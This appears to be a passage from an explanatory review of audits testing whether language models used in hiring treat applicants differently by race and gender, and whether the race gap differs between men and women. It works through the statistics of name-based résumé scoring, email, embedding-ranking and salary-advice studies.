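The analysis also has to account for variation between names. The simplest way is to average the scores for each name and compare the twenty averages. Clustering the standard errors by name allows scores under the same name to be correlated, but tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few names. Another option is to add a random effect for names to the regression from the previous section, which lets each name depart from its group's average. The regression then estimates how much the names vary and widens the uncertainty around the interaction to match, but the estimate of that variation is unreliable with only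 a few names per group. Ignoring the variation between names gives a smaller standard error, which is correct only for a conclusion about those twenty names.

*Auditing a Moving Target* makes 5,400 requests in each run of a model, or 450 for each combination of gender and origin. Each set of 450 uses only three names, which the paper lists as a limitation. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to five models, with five names for each combination of race and gender. They included random effects for names and repeated the analysis without each name in turn, which shows whether a single name is responsible for a result. They still list the small number of names as a limitation.

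### Age, popularity and the order of names

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) compared race with other things a name suggests. They gave five small open models a sentence with a blank, such as one about a person's 45th birthday, and two first names to choose from. Half the pairs contrasted a name popular in the 1980s with one popular in the 2010s, and the other half contrasted a man's name with a woman's. About 10,000 pairs each appeared in 30 sentences, which produced 300,000 choices.

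The order of the two names mattered most, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. The study's coefficients translate into the following changes in the odds that a model chooses a name:

| Feature of the name | Odds multiplied by (lowest to highest model) | Models that favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 2.5 to 22 | 5 of 5 |
| Woman's name | 1.3 to 2.2 | 5 of 5 |
| Older name | 0.9 to 1.9 | 4 of 5 |
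| More popular name | 1.03 to 1.8 | 5 of 5 |
| More typically White name | 0.9 to 1.2 | 3 of 5 |

The comparison is rough because the features have different scales. Some of the preference for older names is reasonable, since people who celebrate a 45th birthday or save for retirement were born before the 2010s. The regression has no term for individual names and does not test whether race and gender interact. But if a name's age and popularity can influence a choice more than race does, an audit whose four groups of names differ in age and popularity can produce a false interaction between race and gender, just as it can when the groups differ in class.

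A strong order effect can also hide bias. Phi-3.5-mini chose the second name only about 4% of the time. Its preference for White names multiplied the odds by 1.2. That would raise a 50% chance by 4.6 percentage points, but it raises a 4% chance by only 0.8. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, which prevents one group from gaining an advantage by appearing first more often, but the order effect still makes the test less sensitive to bias.

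Vohra and Ravikiran found a much smaller order effect when newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked four candidates and could declare ties. When the profiles differed only by name, hobby or neighbourhood, the models tied them every time. When the profiles also differed in quality, the candidate listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. A forced choice between equal candidates has no right answer, so the order can easily decide it. Scoring applicants one at a time avoids this problem.

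### Titles, labels, pronouns and dialect

Other identity signals avoid some of the problems with first names. *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game* (Wei, Carvalho and Stamper, 2024) used a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Lopez". The models it tested, now several generations old, predicted how much money one person would entrust to another. In the base version of Llama2-13B, the effect of the recipient's race depended on the recipient's gender, but the version trained further to follow instructions did not show this interaction.

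The evidence for that interaction is weaker than it looks. The statistical tests treated each group's 272 predictions as independent, but those predictions came from only 17 surnames on each side of the game. The surnames also differed by gender. Llama2's list for Black men included four West African names (Diallo, Balogun, Asante and Mensah), while its list for Black women included only one of these, Asante, so apparent immigrant background could have contributed to the result.

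Pairing every surname with both "Mr." and "Ms." would solve the second problem. If "Booker" suggests a certain class, that adds the same amount to the scores of Mr. Booker and Ms. Booker and cancels out of the interaction. But few common American surnames clearly signal that someone is Black. Williams ranked first on Wei and colleagues' initial list of Black surnames, but fewer than half of the people with that name identify as Black.

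A stated label, such as "Black woman", means the model does not have to infer race or gender, but it can also affect the model's answers more than a name does. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, replaced nationalities with typical first names in questions designed to reveal stereotypes. On questions without enough information to answer, Claude Haiku's bias score fell from 0.290 to 0.091 and GPT-4o's from 0.035 to 0.006. The scores may have fallen because the models are less biased when a question does not state a nationality, or because they do not always recognise the nationality from the name.

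The result can also depend on whether a prompt states the user's race or signals it through dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) asked two models to complete sentences on sensitive topics. Some requests stated that the user was a Black or White man, and others used African American Vernacular English or standard English. With stated labels, Gemma refused or failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often for Black users than for White users. With dialect, the difference almost disappeared, and the answers became slightly more negative in tone. The other model, Qwen, never refused. The study used only one wording for each dialect, and it cannot show whether gender changes the effect because every labelled user was a man.

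Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts, and signalled the user's race through names, labels, dialect or earlier conversations. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, while labels and dialect often produced one. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some signals and White users with others. The study tested advice to users, not judgements of applicants, but it shows that a race gap found with one signal may not appear with another.

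| Signal | What else changes | Use in an interaction audit |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Class, age, popularity, apparent origin | Tests the cue that most résumés contain |
| Title and surname | Class and origin, which cancel if both genders share surnames | Separates gender from the other associations of a first name |
| Stated labels | The prompt draws attention to race and gender | Tests the response to the categories themselves |
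| Pronouns | Little besides gender | Need a second signal for race |
| Dialect | Wording and formality | Needs a second signal for gender |

If names and labels produce the same interaction, an uneven choice of names is unlikely to explain it. An interaction that appears only with names is harder to interpret, because the names may suggest differences in class or age, or the labels may have made the model's answers more cautious. To test the first explanation, auditors can repeat the audit with new names matched on class and age across all four groups. If the interaction disappears, the original names probably caused it.

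## Do hiring audits find that Black men are penalised and Black women are not?

The claim that language models penalise Black men but not Black women comes mainly from an audit of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had the model score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random from 25,000 real résumés on job sites, then added a random name typical of Black women, White women, Black men or White men. The résumés were not identical across groups, but with about 90,000 in each, differences in quality should average out.

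The scores below are relative to White men:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 | +0.112 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.038 |
| Race gap (Black − White) | −0.303 | +0.156 | −0.074 |

The interaction is 0.156 − (−0.303) = 0.459 points. Black women score highest of the four groups, but if the effects of a Black name and a woman's name added up, they would score 0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080, slightly below White men.

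An auditor who compared only races would find an average gap of −0.074, which is not significant at the 5% level. The gap among men is four times as large, and the gap among women is twice as large in the opposite direction. Pooling everyone who is Black or female is even more misleading. An, Huang and colleagues found that this group scored 0.099 points higher than White men, a significant difference that makes the model appear to favour minorities, even though Black men received the lowest scores.

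The paper's tests compare each group with White men, so they do not directly show whether the interaction is significant. As a rough check, the p-value for the average race gap, between 0.05 and 0.1, implies a standard error of about 0.04. The interaction's standard error should be about twice that, so the interaction, 0.459, would be at least five times its standard error. The weakness is that the standard errors allow for differences between jobs but not between names. An, Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data, and in more than 99% of them Black women led White men by more than 0.20 points. A few unusual résumés therefore can't explain the result, but every subsample drew on the same list of names.

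### From a third of a point to a hiring decision

GPT-3.5 mostly gives scores in multiples of five. An average penalty of 0.303 points would result if about 6 in every 100 Black men scored five points lower. Whether losing five points keeps anyone from getting a job depends on the cutoff score.

With a cutoff of 80, about 35% of all applicants pass. Compared with White men, Black women are 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, White women are 1.4 points more likely and Black men are 1.4 points less likely. The race gap (Black minus White) is therefore −1.4 points among men and +0.3 among women, an interaction of +1.7. Black women's lead over White women shrinks to that 0.3 points, and the paper does not test whether it differs from zero. At this cutoff, the results support the claim that GPT-3.5 penalised Black men but not Black women. They are much weaker evidence that it preferred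 Black women to White women.

An, Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the setting. Women scored higher whether the job usually employs many women or few, and Black men scored lower whether it usually employs many Black workers or few. Adding a full job advertisement to the prompt made no important difference, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. The applicant's state did seem to matter. Women's advantage was larger and the penalty for Black men was smaller in California and New York than in Florida, Georgia and Texas. An, Huang and colleagues relate this to how the states vote, but call the evidence suggestive because it comes from only five states.

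### The published version

An, Huang and colleagues' 2025 version in *PNAS Nexus* adds four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. It reports differences in hiring probability of about 1 to 3 percentage points. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary on VoxDev, reports that all five models scored women higher and that most scored Black men below White men. It later describes the bias against Black men as consistent across all five models, but the published abstract mentions only "many models".

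Even if all five models did both things, that would not establish an interaction, because a model with two separate biases, one in favour of women and one against Black applicants, would do the same. Ruling this out requires each model's race gap among women, which VoxDev gives only for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence that later models penalise Black men is therefore better than the evidence that they do not penalise Black women.

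### Ranking résumés by similarity

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested screening with three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers called a vector rather than giving a score or an opinion. Training makes the vectors of related texts more similar and those of unrelated texts less similar. The study used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations.

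The researchers rank applicants by the cosine similarity between each résumé's vector and the job description's vector. They scale both vectors to length 1, multiply the corresponding numbers, and add up the products. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If each text had only two numbers, a job at (0.80, 0.60) and a résumé at (0.60, 0.80) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A different name on the résumé might move it to (0.62, 0.785) and raise the similarity to 0.967. That change matters only if it moves the résumé across the top-10% cutoff. The ranking does contain some information about suitability, since résumés without names were on average 0.0437 more similar to jobs in their own occupation than to other jobs.

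Wilson and Caliskan compared two groups at a time. Each pool contained equal numbers of résumés from both groups, and a chi-square test checked whether one group took up more of the top 10% than chance would allow. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each pairing:

| Pairing | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
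| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and White men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

These figures are counts of tests, not selection rates. With men and women together, the models favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. A test counts the same whether the favoured group took 52% of the places or 90%, so 85.1% is neither the share of White applicants who were selected nor the share of selected applicants who were White. Wilson and Caliskan left out the two pairings that share neither race nor gender, so the table does not show how Black women fared against White men.

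### Do pairwise comparisons test an interaction?

Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the bias against Black men is more than the sum of a race bias and a gender bias. Part of their evidence is that Black men usually lost to both White men and Black women. Rahul and colleagues criticise this criterion because separate penalties for Black applicants and for men would also meet it.

The contrast between 27 significant tests among men and 13 among women is more relevant, but these counts do not measure how much the two gaps differ. Gaps of 6 points among men and 5 among women could produce counts like these if the tests could reliably detect only gaps larger than 5.

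The seven tests that favoured Black women over White women are much better evidence. All 27 tests favoured White men over Black men, so in these seven combinations of model and occupation, the race gaps for men and women were both significant but ran in opposite directions, which an additive bias would not produce. All seven came from two of the three models, e5 and SFR. These two penalised Black men in all 18 of their tests but Black women in only four, whereas the third model, GritLM, penalised both in all nine occupations. However, SFR is a further-trained version of e5, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated models would be.

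When Wilson and Caliskan pooled the races, men's names were favoured in 14 tests and women's names in only three. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because within each race women's names were favoured in more tests than men's. Each test keeps the top 10% of its own pool, so the cutoffs differ, which may explain some of the conflict. The study's comparison between White and Black men is more reliable than its conclusions about gender.

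The result may also depend on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan gave everyone the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, and used 20 first names for each group. To reflect the relative sizes of the two populations, they chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text. When they repeated the overall race comparison with equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 14 tests and White names in six. They did not repeat this comparison separately for men and women.

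Their published name lists allow a partial check. White men's names are about 5.5 times as common as Black men's (comparing geometric means), but White women's are about 27 times as common as Black women's. If the models favour common names, as the reversal suggests, this imbalance should have hurt Black women more than Black men. Name frequency could therefore explain much of the average race gap, but probably not why Black men did worse than Black women. Religion is a more likely source of error, because the Black men's list includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, while the women's list has few similar names besides Aisha. Some of the penalty attributed to Black men could be a response to names that sound Muslim.

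### Acceptance and rejection emails

In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of a job application. The prompts included no résumé and did not specify the outcome, so the model had to choose one. The 820 prompts combined 41 job roles (one unspecified), four levels of qualification and five wordings. Fifty first names represented each of six groups: White, Black and Hispanic men and women. A classifier then sorted more than two million emails into acceptances and rejections.

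The acceptance rates for seven of the roles, which all five models received, allow a separate calculation of the interaction for each model:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 54.89% | 53.89% | 52.61% | 55.36% | −1.00 | +2.75 | +3.75 |
| Llama2-7b | 49.70% | 49.99% | 49.72% | 51.00% | +0.29 | +1.28 | +0.99 |
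| Llama2-13b | 34.69% | 33.42% | 35.13% | 33.15% | −1.27 | −1.98 | −0.71 |
| Llama2-70b | 26.66% | 27.23% | 26.59% | 28.06% | +0.57 | +1.47 | +0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.11% | 25.29% | 27.23% | 26.25% | +0.18 | −0.98 | −1.16 |

Only Mistral-7b shows the pattern clearly. Its interaction is about six times the standard error implied by the number of emails, while the other four models' interactions are less than twice theirs. GPT-3.5's interaction is in the opposite direction from the résumé study's, but it wrote only 19,200 emails, so the standard error is about 1.5 points. Its result is still compatible with an interaction of +1.7, the size that An, Huang and colleagues found at their cutoff.

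Mistral's interaction also depends on one phrase. Across all 41 roles, it is +12.6 points when the prompt describes the applicant as "somewhat qualified", and between −0.1 and +1.3 points at the other three qualification levels. Mistral accepts nearly all "highly qualified" applicants and almost no unqualified ones, so a name can hardly change those outcomes. When the prompt does not mention qualifications, Mistral accepts about 77% of applicants, so a name could change more outcomes, but the interaction is still only +1.3 points.

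Mistral's large interaction reflects a low acceptance rate for White women more than a penalty on Black men. Among "somewhat qualified" applicants, it accepted 52.8% of White men, 51.2% of Black women, 48.6% of Black men and 42.9% of White women. Black women were therefore only 1.6 percentage points behind White men, while White women were 9.9 points behind. An interaction with the same sign as GPT-3.5's can therefore come from a different ranking of the groups.

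In Llama2-13b, the same phrase, "somewhat qualified", reversed the race gap for both genders. Without any mention of qualifications, the model accepted Black men 1.3 points more often than White men, and Black women 1.8 points more often than White women. With the phrase, it accepted Black men 3.0 points less often than White men, and Black women 4.1 points less often than White women.

In their abstract, An, Acquaye and colleagues rank White men's names highest overall and Hispanic men's lowest, but their results support the second claim better than the first. Averaged over the three models that received all 41 roles, the acceptance rate was 47.0% for Black women, 46.6% for White men and 44.2% for Hispanic men. Across these models, Hispanic men's acceptance rate was 2.2 to 2.8 percentage points lower than White men's. The gap between Hispanic and White women ranged from −1.8 to +2.1 points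 and was more favourable than the men's gap in every model. In this experiment, a larger penalty for minority men than women is therefore more consistent for Hispanic names than for Black ones.

### How large the effects are, and what they leave out

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites the three studies as examples of conflicting results. They conflict partly because they use different measures. One reports average scores, another counts significant tests, and the third compares each group's acceptance rate with the average for everyone. All three signal race and gender through names and use older models. More recent audits have found different average gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found either no gap or one in favour of Black names in every model it tested from 2024 or later. Chupilkin's *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large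 Language Models* (2026) found higher average ratings for Black applicants and women across 18 models.

The measured effects are small for any one applicant. At the cutoff of 80, GPT-3.5 passes roughly 34.6% of White men and 33.2% of Black men, so Black men pass at 96% of White men's rate. By comparison, Black applicants in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment received callbacks at 67% of White applicants' rate. An, Acquaye and colleagues point out that small differences can accumulate. If an employer used three such screens in a row, Black men would pass all three at about 88% of White men's rate.

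A small penalty can also affect many people if a model is widely used. VoxDev applies GPT-3.5's results to the US labour force and estimates that the biases could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 White women, even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs. The estimate assumes that employers would use the model as the experiment did, with the same cutoff.

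Real screening probably differs from all three experiments. An, Huang and colleagues used short prompts and simple, standardised résumés, and caution that their results may not extend to skilled or managerial jobs. An, Acquaye and colleagues think it unlikely that employers would let a model decide whom to accept while it writes an email. Wilson and Caliskan's similarity ranking is closer to how a screening tool could work, but Wilson and Caliskan tested open models because most commercial tools are closed to outside auditors. An employer may also hide names, add scoring rules or have a recruiter review the list.

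Hiding names would not remove every identity signal. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained "repaired" and "competed". Results also depend on how much other information a résumé contains. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the share of tests that favoured Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%, and the share that favoured women's names rose from 11.1% to 33.3%.

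Records of real applicants can show what a deployed system does. Fortune's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) covers a study of such records, in which racial disparities at individual positions did not show in the overall figures. These records capture the whole hiring process but, like other employment data, do not isolate the effect of race or gender.

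## Why do other audits find no interaction, or a different one?

GPT-3.5 scored Black men lowest when it rated résumés. In other audits, Black women fared worst, White men fared worst, or race mattered but gender hardly changed its effect. In one audit, the result differed between chatbots. Some of these findings only seem to conflict, because the researchers measured different things. Some compared races and genders separately, some compared each group with a résumé that had no name, and few tested whether the race gap differed between men and women.

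### Audits that report race and gender separately

In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, for example in negotiations over a car. Across 42 prompt templates, the advice tended to disadvantage people whose names suggested a racial minority or a woman, and names associated with Black women received the worst outcomes. Separate penalties for race and gender could add up to the same result, so it does not show that gender changed the race gap.

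Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found nearly the reverse in *Auditing large language models*, which tested applications for teaching jobs. When they altered the application materials to imply that candidates belonged to particular groups, the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and this held across several variations of the experiment. Knowledge at Wharton summarises the result as higher ratings for women and people of colour than for White men.

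That summary is compatible with quite different treatment of the four groups, as these invented scores show:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Average race gap | Average gender gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate bonuses | 60 | 65 | 65 | 70 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Penalty for White men only | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | +5 | +5 | −10 |
| Bonus for Black women only | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | +5 | +5 | +10 |

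An audit that reports only the two average gaps would describe all three models as favouring Black applicants and women. But in the last row, Black men and White women gain nothing. In the second row, the interaction has the opposite sign to the one in GPT-3.5's résumé scores.

The same ambiguity affects the largest recent comparison. Gao and colleagues built pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, matched them to 6,007 real entry-level job postings, and asked each model whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. They tested 14 models on race, with 24,024 pairs per model, and 13 of them on gender, with 48,048 pairs. Here are some of the results in percentage points, with the signs reversed to match the tables above:

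| Model | Released | Race gap (Black − White) | Gender gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | −2.12 | −1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | +0.35 (not significant) | +5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | +3.01 | +0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | +1.04 | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | +0.14 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | +1.60 | +0.67 |

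GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White or male applicants. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after a correction for the number of models. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

To study gender, Gao and colleagues wrote every profile in four versions: Black man, Black woman, White man and White woman. Their data could be used to test for an interaction, but the paper reports only the average gaps. If the race gap within each gender were as precisely estimated as the published race gaps, the interaction's standard error would be about 0.14 to 0.36 points, depending on the model. It would then be easy to detect an interaction of +1.7 points, the size that An, Huang and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 imply at a cutoff of 80.

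Gao and colleagues report that race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, but this does not show an interaction. Each model contributes only one race gap and one gender gap to the correlation. The invented models A, B and C from the first section have the same average gaps but interactions of 0, +8 and +16, so all three would be the same point on the graph. The correlation is about 0.31 when calculated from the published gaps of the 13 models, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5. Among the later models, a larger preference for Black names did not go with a larger preference for women.

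### A direct test that found no interaction

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested directly for an interaction between race and gender and found no evidence of one. They mainly studied the wording of job advertisements, and wrote 20 pairs in which both versions had the same job title. One version used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other used coded exclusionary language, such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style". Six small open models rated the jobs from 1 to 10 in two roles. As a recruiter, the model rated how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate of a stated race. As a job seeker, it was assigned a race and rated its interest in the job.

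| Role and wording | White | Black | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | +1.29 |
| Recruiter, exclusionary | 6.16 | 6.25 | +0.09 |
| Job seeker, inclusive | 8.11 | 8.48 | +0.37 |
| Job seeker, exclusionary | 7.42 | 6.88 | −0.54 |

Exclusionary wording lowered recruiter scores by 2.20 points for Black candidates and 1.00 for White candidates. This mostly removed an advantage that non-White candidates had under inclusive wording, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi call it a penalty on them. On average, Black candidates still scored slightly above White candidates under exclusionary wording. The exception was Mistral, which scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White candidates.

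Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested the interaction in a follow-up in the job-seeker role, with four racial groups and two genders. For each model and advertisement, they subtracted the man's rating from the woman's, then tested whether these differences varied by race. This is equivalent to testing whether racial differences varied by gender. The p-values were 0.62 for inclusive wording and 0.21 for exclusionary wording.

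The averages suggest that the interaction was small in this experiment, though a p-value of 0.21 does not show that it was zero. With exclusionary wording, Black women averaged 6.80 and Black men 6.78. No racial group had a gender difference above 0.16 points, so the interaction between Black and White job seekers was at most about 0.18 points in either direction. That is up to a third of the size of the race gap, which was −0.54 in the earlier experiment without gender labels. The true interaction might be somewhat larger than these averages suggest because of chance, and the paper gives no confidence interval.

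A better reason not to apply this result to hiring is that the follow-up used the job-seeker role, in which gender mattered least. In a separate experiment, recruiter scores for women were 0.82 points lower when an advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive" than when it used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". In the job-seeker role, the difference was 0.12 points and not significant. The recruiter experiments varied either race or gender, never both, so they did not test whether gender changes the race gap when a model scores someone else.

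Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest another explanation for the conflict with earlier audits. They chose the exclusionary phrases for their racial associations, and this choice may have limited the effect of gender. Advertisements with gendered wording might produce an interaction. The researchers have not tested this, but the experiment would be simple.

### Comparisons with a nameless résumé

*Fairness Is Not Enough* used a different baseline in its main analysis, comparing each of six groups (Black, Hispanic and White men and women) with résumés whose names were redacted. The audit asked 13 versions of eight public chatbots to rate three résumés from 1 to 100, each under 18 names and with the name redacted. One applicant was highly qualified for a finance job, one was well qualified for a job in human resources (HR), and one was underqualified for a senior job in fraud prevention.

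Comparing a named group with a nameless applicant combines the effect of belonging to the group with the effect of having a name at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the fraud résumé 8.3 to 23.8 points lower for every group than for the nameless applicant. The part of that drop that all the groups share does not affect the race gap, so a group can differ significantly from the control and still receive the same treatment as every other named group.

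The published averages still make it possible to calculate the interaction between the Black and White groups. For the HR résumé, two versions of Gemini give opposite results:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −14.9 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −6.0 | +9.6 | −0.6 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.6 | −6.4 | +1.8 | +2.0 | −4.8 | +0.2 | +5.0 |

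The first four columns show how each group's score differs from the nameless résumé's. Flash scored White men about nine points below the other three groups, which closely matches the invented model that penalised only White men. Pro scored Black men lowest and treated Black and White women almost alike, as GPT-3.5 did in An, Huang and colleagues' audit. Flash and Pro are the two versions whose interactions were significant only without a correction for 13 tests.

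An auditor's description of Flash would depend largely on the analysis they chose. An auditor who looked only at the average gaps, +4.5 for race and +4.4 for gender, would report that the model favoured Black applicants and women. One who compared each group with the nameless résumé would report that all four groups scored lower than it did. Only the race gaps within each gender show that the model favoured Black applicants among men but not among women.

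The interaction has no consistent direction across the 13 versions and three résumés. It is positive in 20 cases, negative in 17 and exactly zero in two. Much of this variation may be noise, because each group had only three first names. The audit describes nine ratings per group, but the degrees of freedom in its interaction tests imply 18.

The two zeros came from Grok 3, which gave the finance and HR résumés the same average score under every group of names. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a model that gives nearly every applicant the same score, suitable or not, may show no interaction for that reason alone. In a second experiment, Grok scored three applicants for the HR job and gave the HR applicant 92, the fraud applicant 92 and the finance applicant 89. ChatGPT's standard version gave the same applicants 83, 61 and 24.

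The five audits therefore provide very different evidence about whether gender changes racial bias:

| Audit | Identity signal | Outcome | Evidence on the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim, Salinas and Nyarko | Names | Advice about a person | A ranking with Black women last |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Names and pronouns | Rating of suitability | Separate race and gender gaps |
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Yes or no to a phone interview | Separate gaps, although the design crossed race and gender |
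| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated labels | A persona's interest in a job | Direct test, not significant |
| *Fairness Is Not Enough* | Names | Rating from 1 to 100 | Comparison with a nameless résumé, plus exploratory tests |

### Did newer models reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal in their results to changes between generations of models, probably in post-training. This could explain why older audits tend to find a preference for White names and newer ones do not. However, their older generation is a single model, GPT-3.5, and other audits disagree with theirs about its gender bias. In An, Huang and colleagues' audit, women's pass rate at a cutoff of 80 was slightly over 2 percentage points higher than men's, while in Gao and colleagues' audit, women's callback rate was 1.92 points lower than men's.

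The two audits also differed in strictness. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 91% of applicants in Gao and colleagues' experiment, while about 35% passed the cutoff of 80 in the other audit. This difference could easily change the size of a gap. But if a woman's name raises every score by a similar amount, no cutoff can turn the advantage into a disadvantage, so the reversal must have another cause, such as the question, the candidate profiles, the names or the exact version of GPT-3.5.

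Two audits of a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also found different gaps. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it had almost no gender gap (+0.03 points) and a race gap of only +0.37. With the HR résumé in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, both gaps were more than four points on the rating scale. The units differ and the second audit is much smaller, but the model's generation can't explain the difference.

Some of the seemingly conflicting findings about newer models may be compatible. VoxDev reports that most of the five models An, Huang and colleagues tested, four of which were newer than GPT-3.5, scored Black men below White men. Gao and colleagues found average race gaps that were close to zero or favoured Black names. The same model could show both patterns. For example, GPT-4o-mini's average race gap of +0.61 could come from a gap of −0.50 among men and +1.72 among women. Gao and colleagues have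 not published their results by gender, which could show whether it does.

### Scores, choices and salaries

The form of the question can greatly change the apparent size of a bias. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between matched résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and they chose the woman more often. The Manhattan Institute notes that the models' assessments were closer to parity when they rated résumés one at a time.

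The same small preference can produce a score gap that looks negligible and a large gap in choices. Suppose a model rates one applicant 0.5 points higher than another on average, on a 100-point scale, and each rating varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model has to choose between them and picks whichever it rates higher, it picks the favoured applicant about 76% of the time, because the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71.

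Forced choices can also hide an interaction. If the race gap in the private ratings is −1 among men and −2 among women, average scores would show that the gap is twice as large among women. In a forced choice, the model would pick the Black man about 8% of the time and the Black woman about 0.2%. Both figures are close to zero, so an auditor might conclude that the bias is nearly the same for both genders.

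The choice format does not determine the direction of the bias, though. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) asked several mid-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for 332,044 real job postings. Women's share of callbacks ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% depending on the model. Most of these models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, while the models Rozado tested favoured women.

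The same model can favor women on one outcome and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more hireable and more qualified than men, but most recommended lower pay for women. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), four models recommended higher salary targets for men in 80,000 queries that signalled gender through names. The average difference ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Claude. One of the four, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gender gap in Gao and colleagues' callback test.

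These are gender gaps, not interactions between race and gender, but they do show that "the bias of a model" is too broad a description. An interaction found in scores could disappear or reverse in salaries, so an auditor would have to measure both to find out.

### Details in the prompt

Sparse prompts may exaggerate bias by giving a model little else to respond to. Kitahara and Yamaguchi told the model in their recruiter prompt that the candidate was exploring new opportunities and that no other background was available. They list the lack of detail as a likely reason for the large effects. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko found that a relevant number in the prompt could counteract the disparities in advice. Other details had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased the disparities.

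Richer prompts do not reliably remove bias either. Gaebler and colleagues' pattern survived changes to the application materials, and a full job advertisement made no important difference to An, Huang and colleagues' results. Instructions can matter more. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a change of instructions roughly halved the salary gap between men and women for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, three of the models that the study tested in the ordinary recruiter role:

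| Model | Men's salary advantage, first instruction | Men's salary advantage, other instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $2,297 | $1,130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $1,774 | $899 |
| DeepSeek | $3,486 | $1,924 |

The direction stayed the same, so this kind of change better explains why audits disagree about size than why they disagree about direction. The wording of the job advertisement could better explain reversals, since it changed the race gap from +0.37 to −0.54 in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's job-seeker experiment. But neither result shows that a more realistic prompt creates or removes an interaction between race and gender. Showing that would require testing the same four groups with both a sparse and a realistic prompt.

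### Opposite gaps in different occupations

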